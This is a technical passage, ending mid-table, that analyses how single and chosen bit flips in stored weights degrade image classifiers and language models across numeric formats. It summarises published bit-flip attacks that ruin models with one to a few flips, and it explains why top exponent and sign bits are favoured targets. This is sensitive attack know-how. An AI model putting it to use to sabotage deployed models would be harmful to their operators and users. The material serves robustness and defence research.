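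Language models seem to tolerate bit flips better. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three float16 models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters each, flipping one bit of one weight per trial. Flips that occurred while the model was processing the prompt lowered average accuracy from 76.3% to 74.9% on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 42.4% to 38.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

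These averages limit how much damage flips in the top exponent bit could have done. If the flips were spread evenly over the 16 positions, one trial in 16 hit that bit. Even if those trials caused the whole 1.4-point loss on ARC, they lost only about 22 points each on average, which would leave their accuracy near 54%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many top-exponent flips evidently left the model working. The HumanEval programming result suggests that flips in other bits also did harm. If every top-exponent flip had reduced the score to zero and no other flip had had any effect, the average score would have fallen by 2.7 points, but it fell by 4.2. A small error has many more chances to affect the result when the model writes a long program than when it gives a single answer letter.

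Normalization may explain some of this tolerance. Suppose a damaged weight of 1,311 receives an input of 0.5 and adds 655 to one entry in a list of 4,096 activations, each about 1 in size. RMS normalization then divides the list by about 10, shrinking the other entries to about a tenth of their usual size. In bfloat16 the damaged entry would be about 3 × 10^36, and normalization would shrink the others to nearly zero. This example shows how some of the information can remain after a weight grows by a factor of 65,536, although the calculation is simplified and real language models add other paths around each layer.

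Huang and colleagues also flipped chosen bit positions in activations. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi, the smallest of their models, scored 84.0% without faults and 62.8% with the top exponent bit flipped. Flips in other positions gave scores between 80.5% and 92.9%. Some of these are well above the fault-free score, so the measurements must be noisy, but the drop from flipping the top exponent bit is larger than the noise and recurred in the other models.

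### Bfloat16 against its neighbours

Bfloat16 ranks last in two comparisons. In one, Huang and colleagues rank formats by how well language models recover from a flip. From best to worst, the order is quantized integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16, but they give no figures. They attribute bfloat16's position to its large exponent field. This explains why it does worse than float16, but not why it does worse than float32, which has an exponent field of the same size. The gap between bfloat16 and float32 probably arises because each trial flips a single bit. Bfloat16 weights have half as many bits, so the flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit. At a fixed bit error rate, the gap should mostly disappear.

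In *MPGemmFI*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared bfloat16 with float16 and with TF32, a 19-bit format for matrix multiplication that combines float32's eight exponent bits with float16's ten mantissa bits. Across five models, bfloat16 was on average 3.97 times less resilient than float16 and 3.11 times less resilient than TF32. The models included an image classifier, a small language model and a program that plays the video game Pong.

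This study injected faults into calculations rather than stored weights. Each trial flipped one, two or four bits in a single product w × x of a matrix multiplication before adding it to the sum. The error affected only one calculation, whereas a flipped weight distorts every later answer. This helps explain why the losses were modest. The largest was in the image classifier ResNet-18, where four flips in a bfloat16 product reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 85.9%. BERT, the language model, fell from 81.6% to 78.6%, and the Pong player hardly changed in any format.

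Float16 did better than bfloat16 even though its faults changed the result more often. In ResNet-18, a single flip altered the sum in 76% of float16 trials but in only 40% of bfloat16 trials. Many of the products being summed are exactly 0, and a flip in the second-highest exponent bit turns a float16 zero into 0.0078, which is large enough to change the sum. In bfloat16 the same flip gives about 10^−19, which is too small to change it. The bfloat16 errors that did change the sum were much larger, and this evidently mattered more than how often they occurred.

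The threefold gap between bfloat16 and TF32 is harder to explain, because both formats have eight exponent bits and therefore the same worst case. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16 in bfloat16 and one time in 19 in TF32, so it is only about a fifth more likely in bfloat16. Fang and colleagues point to the ratio of exponent to mantissa bits, but this alone would not produce a threefold gap. In ResNet-18, single flips changed the sum in only 14% of TF32 trials, about a third of the bfloat16 rate, but in two of the other models the two rates were similar. The factor of 3.11 probably depends a good deal on the particular models and should not be treated as a property of the format.

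Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assumed that the top exponent bit was protected, so their experiments help to isolate its effect. They also multiplied each layer's weights by a constant before storing them, so that the largest was just under 2. At a bit error rate of one in a thousand, ResNet50, another image classifier, was 59.9% accurate in float16 and 53.8% in float32, compared with about 76% without faults. AlexNet did slightly better in float32. Results varied by several percentage points between trials, so the two formats were about equally robust with the top exponent bit protected. In Bacellar and colleagues' experiments, unprotected float32 networks collapsed at an error rate a hundred times lower, but those networks were small and of a different kind.

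*SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single, deliberately chosen bit can reduce a bfloat16 language model's accuracy to nearly zero on standard tests. One of these tests is multiple-choice, and scoring well below chance on it suggests that the damaged models stopped producing usable answers.

### What a scale does for FP8

An unscaled cast to FP8 replaces each weight with the nearest E4M3 number and stores nothing else. In the example layer, whose largest weight is 0.5, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.02 into 5, ten times that maximum, and 0.5 into 128. Very small weights also become large. E4M3 stores numbers below 0.0156 without the usual leading 1, and flipping the top exponent bit restores the 1 as well as raising the exponent. A weight of 0.01, stored as 0.0098, becomes 3.25.

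Quantizers normally divide the weights by a scale first. If the scale maps the largest weight to E4M3's maximum of 448, the example layer has a scale of 0.5 / 448 ≈ 0.001116. The weight 0.02 comes to 17.9 units and rounds to 18, which is 1.125 × 2^4. Its exponent field is 4 + 7 = 11, or 1011, so the top exponent bit is already 1. Flipping each of the eight bits gives:

| Bit | Stored bit | E4M3 number after the flip | New weight |
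|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 0 | −18 | −0.020 |
| exponent, worth 8 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.00008 |
| exponent, worth 4 | 0 | 288 | 0.32 |
| exponent, worth 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| exponent, worth 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.010 |
| mantissa, worth 1/2 | 0 | 26 | 0.029 |
| mantissa, worth 1/4 | 0 | 22 | 0.025 |
| mantissa, worth 1/8 | 1 | 16 | 0.018 |

The worst outcome is now 0.32, compared with 5 for the unscaled cast. The largest finite E4M3 number is 448, so if the stored scale is intact, a finite flipped weight in this layer can be at most 448 × 0.001116 = 0.5. An int8 layer has nearly the same limit.

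Scaling works here by moving the weights toward the top of the format's range. Only weights below 2 units, or 1/224 of the largest weight, still have a 0 in the top exponent bit. If the weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is a fifth of the largest weight, fewer than 2% are that small. Flipping the top exponent bit can still multiply one of them by 256, but the result stays within the layer's range. The same flip shrinks the other 98% of the weights.

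The limit on a flipped weight's size depends on the largest weight in the tensor, so a single outlier loosens it. If one weight is 50 times the typical size, E4M3 stores a typical weight as about 9, and a flip can raise it to 144, which is 16 times its correct value. A quantizer that leaves headroom also loosens the limit. If it maps the largest weight to 112 instead of E4M3's maximum of 448, a flipped weight can be four times as large as any weight in the original tensor.

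Scaling weights up to bfloat16's maximum of 3.4 × 10^38 would impose a similar limit on flipped weights, but ordinary bfloat16 models don't benefit from this because they have no scales and their weights stay at their trained values, mostly below 1.

### Not-a-number codes

The limit applies to finite numbers, and one flip can still produce NaN. In E4M3, a value is NaN when the seven bits after the sign are all 1. One flip can therefore turn a weight into NaN if exactly one of those bits is 0, which is the case for weights with magnitudes of 1.875, 30, 120, 240, 352, 416 and 448.

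The maximum, 448, is on that list because its pattern differs from NaN only in the last mantissa bit, normally the least harmful bit in a weight. If a quantizer maps the largest weight in each tensor to 448, every tensor has at least one weight that a single flip turns into NaN. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can find such a weight without a search, so scaling protects FP8 much better against random flips than against chosen ones.

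Under the same bell-curve assumption, about 5% of the weights in a tensor have one of the seven sizes. Only one of the eight bits in each of these weights turns it into a NaN when flipped, so about one random flip in 160 produces a NaN. For 7 billion weights at an error rate of one in a billion, the expected number of NaN weights is about 0.36. The same model in bfloat16 would have an average of seven flipped top exponent bits. These estimates assume an idealized distribution, and real tensors with large outliers will differ somewhat.

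E5M2 does far worse on this measure because every pattern with an all-ones exponent represents infinity or NaN. One flip can therefore turn any weight with a single 0 in its exponent field into one of these values. If a quantizer scaled the same bell curve to E5M2's maximum of 57,344, about 43% of the weights would have such an exponent, and one random flip in 19 would produce an infinity or a NaN. Micikevicius and colleagues removed the infinities from E4M3 to gain range, which also makes it a safer format for stored weights. In unscaled float16 and bfloat16, as in float32, one flip produces infinity or NaN almost only in weights between 1 and 2.

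Software that converts a number too large for E4M3, such as 1,000, may clip it to 448 or return NaN. Vasilev documents that software for Tenstorrent and AMD chips clips, while the library behind Google's JAX returns NaN. The Open Compute Project's standard for these formats permits both. The choice doesn't affect how a processor reads a flipped weight, because no conversion takes place. It can affect the next step if the damaged weight produces an out-of-range activation that the software then converts to FP8, where clipping would limit the damage and NaN would spread it.

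### Experiments with FP8

There is little direct evidence on how bit flips affect stored FP8 weights. The weight experiments described so far used float32, float16, bfloat16 or int8, although 27 of the 86 model files in Yang and Armour's list were in FP8. *The Weight of a Bit* compares weight formats under physical faults, but it covers only float32, float16, int8 and int4. The protection that scaling gives has therefore been calculated for single weights, but no published study has measured how much accuracy an FP8 language model keeps after bit flips in its weights.

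The closest large experiment concerns training. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated permanent defects in an NVIDIA H100 chip and recorded the errors they caused. They then reproduced these errors while training two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in float16, bfloat16 and FP8. The errors hit activations and gradients again and again during a run. Over 7,664 complete runs, the researchers recorded whether training crashed and whether the finished model's perplexity differed by more than 1% from that of a fault-free run. These are the results for the smaller model, with the last column calculated as the remainder:

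| Format | Crashed | Finished with changed perplexity | Finished unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 72.3% |
| bfloat16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 66.8% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% | 57.6% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by bfloat16 and then float16, based on the spread of final perplexities among the runs that finished. The order reverses when the formats are ranked by the share of runs that were undamaged. Which ranking is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. A crash wastes computing time but is obvious, while a slightly worse model may be deployed without anyone noticing.

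Bfloat16's eight exponent bits raise the worst-case effect of a corrupted bit from a factor of 2^16 in float16 to 2^128, although the researchers suggest as part of their explanation that they reduce it. A better explanation is that bfloat16's larger errors crashed more runs, which left fewer damaged models among the runs that finished. For FP8, the researchers argue that the narrow range makes a fault either saturate harmlessly or produce a NaN. In theory, flips in scaled E4M3 weights similarly either stay inside the layer's range or produce a NaN.

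The crash rates themselves don't transfer to a deployed model. A training run can skip an update when it detects a NaN, and later updates can repair small errors. A deployed model has neither safeguard, but it also doesn't accumulate errors over thousands of steps.

### FP4

FP4 has no NaN or infinity, and its values stop at 6. The format is small enough to list every flip in the three bits after the sign:

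| Stored value | Top exponent bit flipped | Low exponent bit flipped | Mantissa bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |

In FP4, flipping the top exponent bit changes a weight by at most 4.5, but flipping the sign bit of a 6 changes it by 12. The most dangerous bit for the largest weights is therefore the sign bit, no longer an exponent bit.

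If the scale maps the example layer's largest weight, 0.5, to 6, one unit equals 0.083. The weight 0.02 then rounds to 0, and the worst flip turns it into 2 units, or 0.17. In practice, FP4 models use a separate scale for each short run of weights, so a flip can't produce a value larger than the largest weight in that run, which is often smaller than the largest in the whole layer.

No single flip can make an FP4 weight enormous, but almost every random flip causes a noticeable error in the weight. In bfloat16, flipping the last mantissa bit changes a weight by less than 1%, and even E4M3 has many flips that hardly matter. In FP4, except for flipping the sign of a zero, the smallest change is half a unit, a twelfth of the largest value the format can represent. A top-exponent flip changes a weight by an average of three units across the eight values in the table, which is half the maximum.

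## Integer weights: why random flips do little and chosen flips succeed

In the int8 version of the example layer, the weight 0.02 has the code 5, and one step of the scale is 0.003937. Flipping each of the eight bits in turn gives:

| Bit value | Stored bit | Code after the flip | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 0 | −123 | −0.484 |
| 64 | 0 | 69 | 0.272 |
| 32 | 0 | 37 | 0.146 |
| 16 | 0 | 21 | 0.083 |
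| 8 | 0 | 13 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.016 |

The worst flip moves the weight from 0.02 to −0.48. In float32 the worst flip of the same weight gives 6.8 × 10^36.

Flipping a bit in an integer code adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whereas flipping an exponent bit multiplies the weight by some factor. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes any weight in the layer by 64 steps, or 0.25, whether the weight was 0.4 or almost zero. Flipping the top bit causes the largest change, 128 steps or 0.504, which is just over the size of the layer's largest weight.

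Most flips in an int8 code still change the weight noticeably. Averaged over the eight bits, a flip moves the code by about 32 steps, which is a quarter of the layer's largest weight and several times the example weight. Int8 has neither float32's nearly harmless mantissa bits nor a bit that can make a weight enormous.

### The expected error

For random flips, Bacellar and colleagues calculate the average squared error of one sum, as they do for floating point. Let the codes be c₁ to cₙ, each with B bits, and let y = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. Their Theorem 1 gives

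E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σ xᵢ² + p² × (Σ xᵢ(1 + 2cᵢ))²

The part before the plus sign is again the variance. Flipping the bit worth 2^k, which happens with probability p, changes the code by 2^k and so contributes 4^k to the squared error. Adding up 1 + 4 + 16 + … for all B bits gives (4^B − 1)/3, which is 21,845 for 8 bits and 85 for 4 bits. This part does not depend on the weight's value, so every weight contributes the same error for a given input.

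The second part is the squared bias. Random flips move codes towards the middle of their range on average, because a large positive code can fall further than it can rise. The average damaged code is c − p(1 + 2c), which reaches −1/2 when half of all bits flip. At realistic error rates the bias adds little to the error. For a sum with 4,096 inputs of 1, codes that average zero, the example scale and an error rate of one in a thousand, the variance is about 1.4 and the squared bias about 0.0003.

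Theorem 1 measures the error in steps. To get the error in real weights, multiply by the square of the scale, as Bacellar and colleagues do in their Theorem 3 for a layer whose scale and zero point are intact. For the int8 example, 0.003937² × 21,845 is about 0.34, so for small p

expected squared error ≈ 0.34p × Σ xᵢ²

For float32 weights of 0.02 the number in place of 0.34 would be about 5 × 10^73.

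Whether 0.34p is large depends on the size of the undamaged sum. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, a fifth of the largest weight, the undamaged sum has an average square of 0.01 × Σ xᵢ², and the average squared error is 34p times that. At an error rate of 10^−5, where the float32 networks in Bacellar and colleagues' experiments collapsed, the typical error is about 2% of the sum's typical size. At 10^−3, it is about 18%.

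As in scaled FP8, a single outlier weight weakens the protection. If one weight in the layer were 50 times the typical size instead of five, every step would be ten times as wide, and the typical error at 10^−5 would be about 18%.

### Is lower precision safer?

Going from 8 bits to 4 increases the error variance when errors are measured on the scale of the weights. Theorem 1 seems to support the conclusion of Bacellar and colleagues that lower precision consistently improves resilience, but its variance is measured in steps, which are wider at 4 bits. In steps, the variance falls from 21,845 to 85, a factor of 257. Four-bit codes from −7 to 7 have to cover the same weights as 8-bit codes from −127 to 127, so each step is about 18 times as wide and its square is about 329 times as large, which more than cancels the 257-fold reduction.

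The table shows values calculated with the formula for the example layer, whose largest weight is 0.5. The quantizer maps that weight to the largest code.

| Bits | Step size | Expected squared error at bit error rate p, per unit of Σ xᵢ² | Root-mean-square change from one random flip | Largest change from one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.34p | 0.21 | 0.504 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.36p | 0.24 | 0.516 |
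| 4 | 0.071 | 0.43p | 0.33 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25p | 0.79 | 1.0 |

At the same bit error rate, 8-bit and 4-bit codes have nearly the same expected error, with the 4-bit error slightly larger. The reason is much the same as for exponents in the shorter floating-point formats. In both widths, about three quarters of the squared error comes from the top bit. Every code has exactly one top bit, and flipping it always moves the weight by about the size of the layer's largest weight, so removing low bits leaves this part of the error unchanged.

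The same number of random flips is worse for a 4-bit model than for an 8-bit one. A 4-bit weight has half as many bits, so a random flip hits the top bit one time in four instead of one in eight, and the average squared change per flip is about 2.6 times as large. The 4-bit model's only advantage is that it receives fewer flips at a given error rate, and the figures of 0.34p and 0.43p already include that advantage.

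Bacellar and colleagues used quantizers with a zero point, which spread all the codes over the range of the weights. For the example layer, if the weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, these quantizers give 0.34p at 8 bits, 0.38p at 4 bits and 0.56p at 2 bits. The differences shrink but the order stays the same. The researchers also considered plain integers without a scale, for which Theorem 1 would hold unchanged, but left them out of the experiments because those networks were not accurate enough even before any bits were flipped.

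They nevertheless report a strict hierarchy in which networks with fewer bits survive higher error rates. The evidence is firmest at the two ends of the hierarchy, where floating-point networks collapsed at about 10^−5 and networks with 1-bit weights remained usable up to about 10^−3. The arithmetic supports the large step from floating point to integers, but it gives no reason to expect int4 to beat int8 when both cover the same range.

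A real 4-bit model may cover a narrower range, though, because low-bit quantizers often clip the largest weights to keep the steps small. If the 4-bit quantizer in the example clipped at 0.4 instead of 0.5, its expected error would fall from 0.43p to 0.28p, below that of the 8-bit version. If a 4-bit model withstands bit flips better than an 8-bit one, its narrower range may therefore be the reason, and the same clipping would help the 8-bit model too.

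### Random flips in practice

The results of the two best-known experiments with 8-bit image classifiers match these calculations. Hong and colleagues repeated their exhaustive search on an 8-bit version of LeNet-5 and found that none of its 62,600 parameters were vulnerable, compared with 49% in the float32 version. Quantization lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.24% to 99.03%.

That is strong evidence about single flips in one small network, but it doesn't show what several flips do together. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) tested this on ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier with about 11.7 million weights. In the 8-bit version, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. The float32 version began to malfunction after a single flip of the top exponent bit in a randomly chosen weight.

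A hundred flips among ResNet-18's 93.5 million bits is an error rate of about one in a million. By the estimate above, the typical error in each sum would be about 0.6% of the sum's size, so accuracy should fall only slightly. The result does not show that int8 survives random flips at much higher rates, such as 10^−3, which would mean more than 90,000 flips in the same network.

### Thirteen chosen flips

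Rakin and colleagues then chose the flips. Their attack uses the gradient of the model's error with respect to each stored bit, which estimates how much a change in that bit would raise the error, and ranks the bits by it. With 13 flips, the 8-bit ResNet-18 fell from 69.5% accuracy to about 0.1%, or chance. (The often-quoted starting figure of 69.8% is the accuracy before quantization.)

The other ImageNet models did no better. The figures below are medians over five trials, and each trial ended when accuracy fell below 0.2%.

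| 8-bit model | Weight bits | Accuracy before the flips | Chosen flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

The attacker needed only a sample of 256 images to choose the flips, and the damage carried over to the full validation set.

Attackers favour the top bit. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) ran 7,500 attacks on quantized image classifiers using three methods, including the one from 2019. The attacks changed the top bit in 80.4% of the weights they altered in 8-bit networks and 71.4% in 4-bit networks. One random flip per altered weight would have changed it in 12.5% and 25%, respectively. Most altered weights in the 4-bit networks had only one changed bit, while those in the 8-bit networks usually had one or two.

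The 13 chosen flips do far more damage than 100 random ones mainly because of which weights they change and in which direction. The attack's preference for top bits cannot explain the gap by itself. About 12 of the 100 random flips would also have hit a top bit, nearly as many flips as the whole attack used, and each would have changed its weight by about as much as a chosen flip does. Yet the random flips hardly affected the network.

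The effects of random changes partly cancel. Thirteen equal changes with random signs typically add up to about √13, or 3.6, times the effect of one, whereas 13 changes that all increase the error add up to 13 times. Choosing the direction of each change therefore gains the attacker less than a factor of four. The attacker gains more by picking the few weights, out of millions, to which the error is unusually sensitive. A change in an early layer also alters the inputs of every later layer, where further chosen flips can enlarge the error.

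Rakin and colleagues tested how the depth of the flipped layer affects accuracy in VGG16 on CIFAR-10 images. Twenty flips confined to the first layer reduced accuracy to chance (10.06%), while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%. In an unrestricted attack on the same network, nine of the 15 flips landed in the first six layers. The researchers attribute this to errors growing as they pass through the network, but add that this may be too simple, since the chosen flips were spread fairly evenly in ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry activations past some layers.

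The two layers also differ in ways unrelated to growth. A weight in VGG16's last layer affects the score of only one class, while a weight in the first layer affects a whole channel that all later layers use. Each sum in the first layer also has only 27 terms (nine pixels in three colours), so the other terms can't easily offset a change as large as the layer's biggest weight.

### Flip counts at 8, 6 and 4 bits

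Rakin and colleagues trained four ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10 at three bit widths and counted the chosen flips needed to bring accuracy below 11%. The table gives the median of five trials, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
| ResNet-32 | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
| ResNet-44 | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
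| ResNet-56 | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

The researchers saw no obvious relation between bit width and the number of flips, and the table supports this. The 4-bit version needed the fewest flips in the shallowest network and the most in the deepest, and the number of flips varies more between trials of the same model than between bit widths.

Using fewer bits also doesn't shrink the worst flip, so it barely hinders an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. Flipping the top bit moves a weight by 1.01 times the layer's largest weight at 8 bits, 1.03 times at 6 bits and 1.14 times at 4 bits.

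### One flip in a language model

Published attacks on large language models need fewer flips than attacks on these classifiers, even though the language models have hundreds of times as many weights. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), which presents an attack that makes a language model give a chosen wrong answer, cites earlier work in which three flips disabled an int8 language model, followed by work in which one flip was enough.

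The single-flip result comes from *SBFA*, which tested int8 as well as bfloat16 versions of seven language models. The int8 versions kept a few small tensors in 16 bits, so the researchers ran one set of attacks only on the integer weights. Restricted in this way, one flip pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 cases (seven models on two tests). These are the results for MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions:

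| Model | Int8 accuracy before | Int8 accuracy after | Flips | Single flips that ruin the int8 model | Single flips that ruin the bfloat16 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 5% | 1 | 2 | 38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79% | 8% | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Gemma3-12B | 64% | 4% | 5 | 0 | 22 |
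| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 52 |

The last two columns show how many of the 100 most promising candidate flips in each format brought accuracy below 25% when made alone. Int8 has far fewer of these flips than bfloat16, which fits the view of Guo and colleagues that int8 is more robust and typically takes more flips to attack. The true difference is probably larger, because the search rejected any flip that took a weight outside its layer's original range. In bfloat16 this excludes nearly all flips of the top exponent bit, which are the most destructive, whereas int8 codes can barely leave the range anyway.

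Each result is the attacker's best of three runs, scored on only 100 questions. A sampling error of a few points hardly matters for a fall from 69% to 0%, but the counts of fatal bits are less stable. *SBFA* gives 4 such bits in one table and 39 in another for what its text describes as the same Llama model in the same setting, with the 16-bit tensors included.

Wang and colleagues looked at many single flips instead of only the worst. They used each of five existing methods to choose 64 bits in each of three language models, then flipped the bits one at a time. The table shows how many of the 64 flips caused a relative accuracy drop of at least 0.1 on exam questions.

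| Method of choosing bits | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL (no data) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-DNL (random inputs at most) | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| GDF (sample text) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker (sample text) | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Rakin and colleagues' method (sample text) | 4 | 5 | 45 |

One flip can therefore be enough, but how easily an attacker finds it depends heavily on the method and the model. AttentionBreaker found damaging bits almost every time in two models and never in the third. The 2019 method was designed to pick bits that do harm together, but most of the bits it picked in Mistral-7B were harmful on their own.

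For Llama-2-7B, relative accuracy drop understates the damage. Of the 64 bits that AttentionBreaker chose, 63 caused a drop between 0.1 and 0.5, a range that includes the 0.47 expected from a model that always gives the same letter. But 61 of the 64 raised the model's perplexity to at least 1,000. For 60 of the bits, at least 90% of the damaged model's answers did not begin with one of the four answer letters. For 25, at least 90% of the answers began with the same token, often a line break or a space. Ruined float32 classifiers fail in much the same way.

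Both studies have limits as evidence about deployed int8 models. Wang and colleagues quantized only the tensor under attack and used a single scale for all its weights, so the largest weight set the step size for the whole tensor. With more scales, many weights would have smaller steps, and a flip could not move those weights as far.

### Outlier activations

The integer format limits how much one flip can change a weight, but the resulting error in the sum is that change times the weight's input, which the format does not limit. Language models usually have a few outlier activations, some of them hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.

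Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs with magnitudes of about 1, and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its sums typically have a magnitude of about 6. If a flip changes the example weight from 0.02 to −0.48 and its input is 1, the sum changes by 0.5, which is small compared with the typical sum. If the input is an outlier of 1,000, the sum changes by 504, not far below the 655 in the earlier float16 example. An int8 flip at an outlier can therefore do about as much damage as one of the worst float16 flips.

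This would also explain why random flips so rarely hit such a weight. If one of the 4,096 inputs is an outlier, only one weight in 4,096 multiplies it, and only one bit in about 33,000 is the top bit of such a weight. An attacker who ranks bits by gradient finds these bits easily, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input. Theorem 1 accounts for outliers through Σ xᵢ². A single input of 1,000 raises the expected squared error of this sum about 245-fold, but nearly all of the increase comes from the rare flips that hit that input's weight, so here too the mean squared error is a poor guide to the effect of a typical random flip.

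Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in outlier activations may partly explain why Gemma-2-2B was so much harder to damage. This is plausible, but they leave the test to future work. Another Gemma model, Gemma3-12B, was the only one in *SBFA* to withstand every single-bit flip of its integer weights on both tests, so Gemma models may share something that makes them resistant. When flips in the 16-bit tensors were also allowed, one flip was enough to damage Gemma3-12B too.

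The location of the fatal weights gives some further support. In Llama-3.1-8B, many were in the down projection matrix of layer 1. When the researchers excluded that matrix, they still found 18 fatal flips, mostly in the down projection of layer 0. (This analysis probably used the bfloat16 version, the study's default.) The down projection is the last step of a layer's feed-forward block, and its output goes into a running list of activations that all later layers read and add to. An extreme value from an early layer can therefore distort nearly the whole computation. In Gemma3-12B, however, the fatal weights clustered in layers 11 to 17.

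Wang and colleagues also flipped the same positions in nine models that answer questions about images, each built on one of the three language models. Further training had changed some of the weights, and each tensor had its own scale. Even so, all 64 of AttentionBreaker's positions from Llama-2-7B, when flipped, at least halved the accuracy of the image models built on it, as did 62 or 63 of the 64 from Mistral-7B. This suggests a weight's place in the network, including which activation it multiplies, matters more than its exact value.

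However, GDF, which uses outlier activations to find vulnerable weights, found only six damaging bits among its 192 picks. It searched only one layer of each model, which may have been the wrong one, but it should have found more if outliers were the whole explanation.

Neither study reports how often the fatal flip was in the top bit. *SBFA* multiplies each weight's gradient by the largest change that one flip can make while keeping the weight within the layer's range. For most int8 codes that change comes from the top bit, or from the bit worth 64 when flipping the top bit would push the weight out of range, so these two bits probably account for most of the flips. The counts by Velčický and colleagues are direct evidence for the top bit, but only in image classifiers.

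Neither study tested int4 language models. The same mechanism should apply to them, because a top-bit flip moves a 4-bit weight by 1.14 times the largest weight that shares its scale. Int4 language models usually have a separate scale for each short run of weights, which reduces the size of the change. If the largest weight in a run is 0.1, the worst flip moves a weight by 0.114. When that weight is multiplied by an outlier of 1,000, the flip still changes the sum by 114, about 18 times the sum's typical size.

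## Sign bits

Every signed format has one bit that determines whether a weight is positive or negative, but flipping it changes floating-point and integer weights by very different amounts. In floating point, the sign has its own field, so a flip turns a weight w into −w, a change of twice its magnitude. The weight 0.02 therefore changes by 0.04, and the example layer's largest weight, 0.5, changes by 1.

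In two's complement a top-bit flip moves every 8-bit code by the same 128 steps, half of the whole range, which is 0.504 in the example layer:

| Weight | After a float32 sign flip | After an int8 top-bit flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0 | −0.504 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.484 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.406 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.205 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.004 |

In int8, the smallest weights change most relative to their size. Flipping the sign bit makes a weight of 0.02 about 25 times as large and reverses its sign, but it turns the largest weight into practically zero. In floating point, the same flip hardly moves small weights but moves the largest about twice as far as any int8 flip could.

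FP8 and FP4 weights also have a separate sign bit. In a scaled FP8 layer, flipping any other bit either produces NaN or keeps the weight's sign, and so moves the weight by at most 0.5. Negating the largest weight moves it by 1, so the worst flips in such a layer, apart from those that produce NaN, are sign flips in its largest weights.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

Hong and colleagues did not consider sign bits a serious threat to float32 models, because negating a weight between −1 and 1 changes it by at most 2. In the March 2026 version of their work, Galil and colleagues report that two chosen sign flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%, from 80.4% to about 0.2%.

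Both findings can be right, partly because the two groups tested different models. Hong and colleagues tested sign flips only in their small MNIST models, not in ResNet-50.

They also asked how many parameters are vulnerable, whereas Galil and colleagues looked for the few worst ones. The two groups roughly agree about typical weights. In many of the models that Galil and colleagues tested, even 100,000 random sign flips (about 0.4% of the weights in ResNet-50) did not consistently reduce accuracy. However, sixteen of their networks lost at least half their accuracy after that many flips.

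A change of 2 is tiny compared with 10^36, but it can be large compared with the sum it affects. If a first-layer sum has 27 terms, with inputs of about 1 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, its magnitude is typically about 0.5. Negating a weight of 0.5 shifts that sum by about 1, twice its usual magnitude.

### Results on 48 image classifiers

Galil and colleagues propose Deep Neural Lesion, which negates the largest weights in a model's first ten layers. It needs no data and doesn't run the model. A variant runs the model once on random noise and also accounts for how strongly each weight affects the output.

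The researchers applied both versions to 48 ImageNet classifiers and published the accuracy loss of each model after one to ten flips. Counting from those results gives the number of models whose relative accuracy drop exceeded 0.1, the threshold that Hong and colleagues used, or 0.9:

| Sign flips | Above 0.1, no input | Above 0.9, no input | Above 0.1, one random input | Above 0.9, one random input |
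|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| 2 | 33 | 9 | 34 | 10 |
| 10 | 48 | 26 | 48 | 28 |

A single sign flip is enough to pass the threshold in more than half of the models, so the choice of weight explains more of the conflict than the number of flips does. A second flip does matter in some models. In MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, the version without any input caused a relative drop of 22.4% with one flip and 99.8% with two.

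The headline result for ResNet-50 depends on the random input:

| Sign flips in ResNet-50 | Relative drop, no input | Relative drop, one random input |
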